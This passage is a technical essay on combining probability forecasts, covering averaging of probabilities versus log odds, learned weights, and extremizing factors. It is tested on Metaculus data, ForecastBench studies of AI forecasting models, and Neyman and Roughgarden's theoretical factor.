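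Weights are harder to estimate for probability forecasts because we see only whether an event happened, not its true probability, so a good forecaster can look bad for a long time. A larger group also has more weights to estimate. Sevilla's suggestion to weight by track record is therefore probably bad advice for a group of four who have all forecast the same dozen questions, unless one member is obviously much better than the others.

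### Results on AI forecasters

Language models are convenient for testing weights because many of them answer the same questions in the same round and leave long records. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. It uses ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects open questions from prediction markets and public data series and scores the forecasts once the answers are known.

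They arranged 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that every member had answered. In each group they set aside the model with the best Brier score and combined the others two at a time, making 1,121 pairs in total. They used half of the questions to learn weights for each pair and the other half to score the results. The table shows the share of pairs that reached each standard.

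| Method | Matched or beat the strongest model | Came within 5% of its Brier score | Matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities, equal weights | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, equal weights | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Learned weights on probabilities | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned weights on log odds | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |

With equal weights, the mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds again effectively tied. The mean of probabilities matched the strongest model slightly more often, but the difference was 18 pairs out of 1,121, and many of the pairs share a model, so they are not independent evidence. The geometric mean of odds more often met the looser standard of coming within 5% of the strongest model.

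Learning the weights helped much more, which fits the combination puzzle, since there were only two weights to learn and at least 500 questions to learn them from. In 15 of the 16 groups, Peng and colleagues found a pair that came within 5% of the strongest model although neither member did so alone. Larger teams added little. With learned weights on probabilities, at least one pair won in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 12 groups for teams of three and 11 for teams of four or five.

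The best method's two weights need not add up to 1. If both are 0.4 and both models forecast 50%, the combined forecast is 40%. The method can therefore lower every forecast when models overestimate the chance of "yes", the same bias that Simon M found among Metaculus users. Learned weights on log odds cannot lower a forecast of 50%, because its log odds are zero and zero times any weight is still zero. That may be why learning helped so much more on the probability scale. It is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Peng and colleagues concluded from a control experiment that correcting each model separately could not generally explain their results.

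Two features of the set-up probably inflate the results for the learned weights. Some ForecastBench questions have several related parts, and the main experiment seems to have divided the parts at random, so one part could help set the weights for another. The random division also means the weights did not have to carry over from past questions to future ones, as they would in real use. The figure of 11 groups out of 16 is even more favorable, because it counts the best pair in each group, chosen after the scores were known. The 28.1% is a better guide to what a pair of models with learned weights can do.

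The gains were largest on financial questions. Even the strongest models had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247 on those questions, barely better than always saying 50%, compared with 0.075 to 0.111 on politics. Peng and colleagues suggest that a pair has more room to catch up when the leading model is weak.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined forecasts from a single source instead. Murphy built an AI agent that searches the web and keeps a running written summary of the evidence, and ran it five times on each of 400 ForecastBench questions. Runs can reach different answers because their searches differ. One question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one run, the agent noticed that the site used static maps and gave a final forecast of 28%. It missed this in the other four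 runs, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%, though the answer turned out to be no.

Accuracy improved as Murphy averaged more runs, and averaging log odds gave a small but inconsistent further gain over averaging probabilities. Murphy attributes the gain partly to log odds keeping the result further from 50% when the runs agree. Murphy also says that averaging log odds reduces the effect of crashes, because a failed run counts as a forecast of 50%. If four runs give 95% and the fifth fails, the mean of probabilities drops to 86%, while the geometric mean of odds drops only to about 91%. This second advantage is useful to engineers but isn't relevant to combining the opinions of people who have thought about the question.

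One could expect little more than a small gain from similar runs. In a related test where the agent could see market prices, its forecasts on market questions typically varied by about 3 percentage points between runs. For forecasts of 77% and 83%, the two rules give results less than 0.2 points apart.

### Why the results differ

None of these studies tested why pooling odds did better on Metaculus but not for pairs of AI models, so what follows is interpretation. The most likely reason is calibration. Suppose one forecaster says 60% and another 98%. The mean of probabilities is 79% and the geometric mean of odds is about 90%. The Brier score favors whichever is closer to the true frequency, so pooling odds does better if such events happen more than about 84% of the time. That is likely in a crowd whose forecasts tend to be too cautious, as Metaculus forecasts were in the site's early years,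 and less likely when the 98% comes from an overconfident model. Murphy found the agent overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others, and neither rule would do much better than the other on such a mixture.

Group size probably matters too, because a confident but mistaken forecaster is half of a pair but only about one in 78 of a typical Metaculus crowd. The measures differed too, as Simon M compared average scores, while Peng and colleagues counted how often a pair caught up with a rival and did not report log scores.

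The AI results do not settle the dispute over very small probabilities. Murphy's agent could not submit a forecast below 2% or above 98%. Peng and colleagues allowed forecasts of exactly zero, but when one model gave a zero, they set the combined forecast to zero under every rule, including the mean of probabilities, unless the other model's forecast was 100%. This removed the case in which the mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds differ most.

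## When to push the pooled forecast further from 50%

The geometric mean of odds may suit a cautious crowd simply because it tends to give bolder answers. Extremizing makes the answers bolder on purpose:

pooled log odds = d × average log odds

A factor d above 1 helps if the forecast is on the right side of 50% and hurts if it isn't.

One reason to extremize is that individual forecasters are often underconfident. If people say 70% about events that happen 80% of the time, an extremizing factor of about 1.64 corrects their forecasts. The same correction would apply even to a single forecaster.

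Extremizing can also help when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because each may hold different evidence and averaging their forecasts does not combine that evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give the example of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads should put the chance of heads on another flip at two thirds. If both see heads, the chance given both flips is three quarters, but any average of their forecasts is still two thirds. Multiplying the log odds of the average by about 1.58 gives three quarters.

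The right factor for calibrated forecasters therefore depends on how much their evidence overlaps. If they have all read the same news, the factor is 1. If they start from 50% and their evidence is independent, the factor equals the number of forecasters, which means multiplying their odds together. Real groups fall in between.

Another way to choose the factor is to find the one that would have worked best on past questions. Satopää and colleagues did this for their 69 geopolitical events and arrived at a range from 1.161 to 3.921, which is wide enough to move a pooled forecast of 80% to anywhere from 83% to 99.6%. Sevilla also worried about overfitting, since a factor chosen and scored on the same questions may do well only because of chance features of those questions.

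### The dispute over Metaculus forecasts

In the comments on Sevilla's September post, Simon M tried a factor of 2.5 on the 847 Metaculus questions. With recency weights, the Brier score barely improved, from 0.116 to 0.115, but the log score got worse, from 0.370 to 0.386. A factor of 2.5 turns a forecast of 90% into 99.6%, and the log score penalizes mistakes at that level of confidence far more heavily than the Brier score.

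This lowered Sevilla's confidence in extremizing. Neyman then suggested a smaller factor, and Sevilla reran the script with 1.5. The extremized forecast came first, which he said restored his faith in the method. He concluded that it had been silly to recommend one fixed factor, which led to his October advice to fit d to a community's own record.

Simon M disagreed with this conclusion. Unless forecasts are perfectly calibrated, some factor will always improve them in hindsight, so finding one is little evidence that it will improve future forecasts. By Metaculus' own measure, the community's forecasts were also 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards, so a factor fitted mostly to the early years would correct for underconfidence that had largely disappeared. Simon M added that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see each other's numbers, as they can on Metaculus,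 because their forecasts then share more information.

Sevilla accepted part of this and admitted that his case relied heavily on the academic tradition of extremizing. But he expected a community's level of confidence to change slowly, so recent underconfidence would be a fair guide to the next few questions. He gave about a 70% chance that an extremizing factor fitted to the last 100 resolved questions would beat the plain geometric mean of odds on the next 100.

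Simon M tested the idea on past data by repeatedly fitting the factor to the previous 100 questions and using it on later ones. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the extremized forecast did marginally better than the plain geometric mean of odds and the median, but the three were almost indistinguishable. Simon M did not think the result justified a probability of 70% and offered to bet at those odds. This was the fairest test in the exchange because it used only what a forecaster could have known at the time. About 200 questions are too few to rule out a small benefit, but they make a large one unlikely.

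### Whether log odds win only by being bolder

Mennen suspected that averaging log odds did better on such data only because it corrected underconfidence, and so predicted that the advantage would disappear if one extremized each average by its own best factor.

Sevilla tested extremizing on Metaculus questions, with factors from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.05. With the best factor for each, the mean of log odds and the mean of probabilities tied on the Brier score, but the mean of log odds still did better on the log score. The mean of probabilities needed a larger factor, as one would expect if it starts out less extreme. Sevilla acknowledged that he had chosen both factors in hindsight.

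His later figures for 899 questions suggest that Mennen was mostly right. With recency weights, averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities by 0.022 on the log score before extremizing, but by only 0.005 afterwards (0.350 against 0.355), so about three quarters of the advantage came from giving forecasts further from 50%. The rest may come from how averaging log odds treats very confident forecasts, but a difference of 0.005 without a margin of error is weak evidence for that.

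### A factor from theory

Sevilla still had no way to choose d without looking at the answers. Neyman and the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden supplied one in November 2021. They imagined that someone chooses a pooling rule, and an adversary then decides what each expert knows to make the rule perform as badly as possible. They considered the best rule to be the one that performs best against this adversary.

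Neyman and Roughgarden measure the pooling rule's performance against the estimate one would make before hearing any expert. They calculate how much someone with all the experts' evidence could reduce that estimate's expected squared error, and then what share of that reduction the rule achieves.

Without some limit on the adversary, no rule can guarantee anything. For example, two experts might each see one of two coin flips and forecast whether the flips match. Each says 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume diminishing returns, meaning roughly that an extra expert's evidence adds less when one already has evidence from others. Their exact condition, "projective substitutes", is that when two groups of experts get the same additional evidence, one group's prediction of the other's estimate never becomes less accurate on average.

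Under this condition, they recommend the following factor for n experts:

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

The table shows the factor and the share of the possible improvement that each method guarantees.

| Experts | Factor d | One expert at random | Plain average | Extremized average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 1.42 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
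| 7 | 1.58 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

As the group grows, the factor approaches √3, or about 1.73. It stays moderate because the same factor has to work both when experts have identical evidence, so their average needs no extremizing, and when they have independent evidence, so it needs a great deal. The guarantees become very weak for large groups. For 78 forecasters, the typical number in Simon M's data, the extremized average guarantees only about 3% of the possible improvement and the plain average about 2%. Actual results can be far better, but how much better doesn't follow from the theorem.

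Toby Ord had already described a case where the assumption of diminishing returns fails. Three players, A, B and C, each receive one card from a shuffled Jack, Queen and King, and the King wins. A and B look at their own cards and each privately give C a 50% chance of winning. A player holding the King would have said 0%, so C must have it and the right answer is 100%. Every average of the two forecasts is 50%, and extremizing leaves 50% unchanged.

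The second player's evidence here improves the forecast more than the first's. Someone who knows nothing about the cards should give C one chance in three, for an expected Brier score of 0.222. Learning A's card lowers that by 0.056, to 0.167. Learning B's card as well lowers it by 0.167, to zero, a drop three times as large. Sevilla thought such cases were unusual and that diminishing returns were a plausible assumption for most forecasts, though not guaranteed.

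### Moving away from a baseline

Neyman and Roughgarden's method moves the average away from the experts' shared starting estimate, which need not be 50%. Sevilla adapted it to log odds:

pooled log odds = b + d × (average log odds − b)

Here b is the log odds of a baseline, such as the share of similar past questions that resolved "yes". If the baseline is 50%, b is zero and the formula reduces to ordinary extremizing.

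For three forecasts of 75%, the average log odds are 1.099 and d is about 1.415. Multiplying the two pushes the forecast away from 50%, to log odds of 1.555, or a probability of 82.6%. With a baseline of 36%, b is −0.575, and the result is −0.575 + 1.415 × 1.674 = 1.794, or 85.7%. This is higher because the evidence has moved the forecasters further from 36% than from 50%, and the formula multiplies that larger distance by the same d.

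*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example of the error that can come from ignoring the baseline. Two experts start from a baseline of 80%, or odds of 4, and independent evidence moves each to odds of 8. Each expert's evidence has doubled the odds, so the correct combined odds are 16, or 94.1%. Extremizing away from 50% with d = 2 gives odds of 64, or 98.5%, because it counts the baseline twice. Extremizing away from 80% with the same factor gives the correct answer.

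The choice of baseline can greatly change estimates of AI risk. The three invented estimates used earlier, 1%, 10% and 50%, have a geometric mean of odds of 9.4%. Extremizing by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for three people lowers this to 3.9% with a baseline of 50%, but raises it to about 21% with a baseline of 1%. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a baseline. Without a good argument for a particular one, extremizing such estimates mostly adds an assumption about what the experts believed before they saw any evidence.

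### Sevilla's test and his new default

In December, Sevilla tried Neyman and Roughgarden's factor on 899 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions. These are the main results with recency weights:

| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical factor, moving away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Factor of 1.55, fitted in hindsight, moving away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Theoretical factor, moving away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
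| Metaculus prediction (774 questions only) | 0.111 | 0.361 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |

The theoretical factor did almost exactly as well as the fitted one, although Sevilla had not adjusted it to the data. This answers Simon M's complaint about choosing factors after the fact, but not the point that the community's calibration has improved. The 899 questions include some from the early years, when the community was underconfident, and Sevilla did not report separate scores for recent questions.

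The best result also depends on hindsight for its 36% baseline, which was the share of resolved questions that had turned out "yes". Sevilla argued that this share was fairly stable. It mostly stayed between 33% and 38% when he resampled the questions at random, and the running share over time mostly stayed between 28% and 37%. He called this weak evidence. The resampling is especially weak because it measures chance variation and ignores change over time.

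It is also unclear why the baseline helped so much. Every pooled forecast ends up higher when moved away from 36% than when moved away from 50%, yet Metaculus users had a reputation for saying "yes" too readily.

Sevilla now tentatively recommended extremizing the average log odds by default, using Neyman and Roughgarden's factor. He was more hesitant about the baseline version, mainly because he knew of no academic precedent, and advised it only where the share of "yes" answers had been reasonably constant. One commenter preferred the baseline version, because 50% is also an arbitrary baseline and usually a worse guess at the forecasters' starting point. For the baseline, the commenter suggested using the final forecast from an earlier round of the same question, or asking well-calibrated people who know little about the subject.

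Neyman had seen a draft and raised three reservations. The share of possible improvement may not be the right measure of success, and Neyman would have preferred one based on how far the pooled forecast is from the true odds, as measured by the log score. It was also unclear what a "baseline" means for log odds, because the theorem is about estimates of quantities such as economic growth. Above all, Neyman thought people should choose the factor from data, with theory only as a guide.

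Neyman also suspected that a group should extremize less when its forecasts are close together, because close agreement suggests overlapping evidence. By that reasoning, the factor for three identical forecasts of 75% should be smaller than the 1.415 in the example above. The published formula depends only on the number of forecasts, not on their spread.

Applying the theorem to log odds may also extremize too much. Neyman and Roughgarden start from an ordinary average, which for probabilities is usually less extreme than an average of log odds. Chen and colleagues worked directly with log odds, for two experts whose evidence is independent given the underlying situation. The rule that minimized their worst-case extra squared error, compared with an ideal forecaster, extremizes by a factor of about 1.17, or only 1.03 in the standard version of the problem, where full knowledge of the situation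 would settle the question. Neyman and Roughgarden's formula gives 1.29 for two experts. Neither result refutes the other, because the two papers define the worst case differently, but Chen and colleagues' newer result is a reason for small groups to extremize log odds only slightly.

### The same factor on AI forecasts

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI forecasting system that uses the theoretical factor. The system runs a language model ten times on each question, and each run searches the news independently. Another run of the model, the supervisor, looks for disagreements among the ten and searches for information to resolve them. The system uses the average of the ten forecasts unless the supervisor is highly confident in its own. It then multiplies the log odds of the resulting forecast by √3, a form of Platt scaling.

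On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the mean of the ten probabilities had a Brier score of 0.1140. Averaging log odds instead of probabilities and extremizing the result by √3 together lowered it to 0.1085. The reported score for Platt scaling is 0.1076, the same as for the complete system, which includes a supervisor. The paper is inconsistent about whether the Platt scaling figure also includes the supervisor's work, which alone lowered the score to 0.1125. If it does, scaling contributed 0.0049, slightly less than the 0.0055 from extremized log odds, so these scores don't show that Platt scaling is the better correction.

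Alur and colleagues chose √3 in advance to avoid overfitting, and their other results support that caution. Platt scaling scored 0.1071 when they fitted it to the same benchmark, leaving out each question in turn. It scored worse, at 0.1104, when they fitted it to a different set of questions. So a factor that works well on one set of questions can be a poor choice for another, as Simon M had warned.

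The factor in Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem is for experts with different evidence, and for ten experts it would be 1.62. Alur and colleagues, however, extremized mainly to correct underconfidence. In one example, the model forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. Its calculations gave the record a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but its final forecast was 97%, to allow for unlikely surprises. Multiplying the log odds by √3 turns 97% into 99.8%.

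The best factor in hindsight was 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72 for the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. About eight superforecasters answered each question, and the formula gives 1.60 for eight experts. Extremizing can apparently help even skilled forecasters in small groups, though the 1.72 too was fitted to the questions used to score it.
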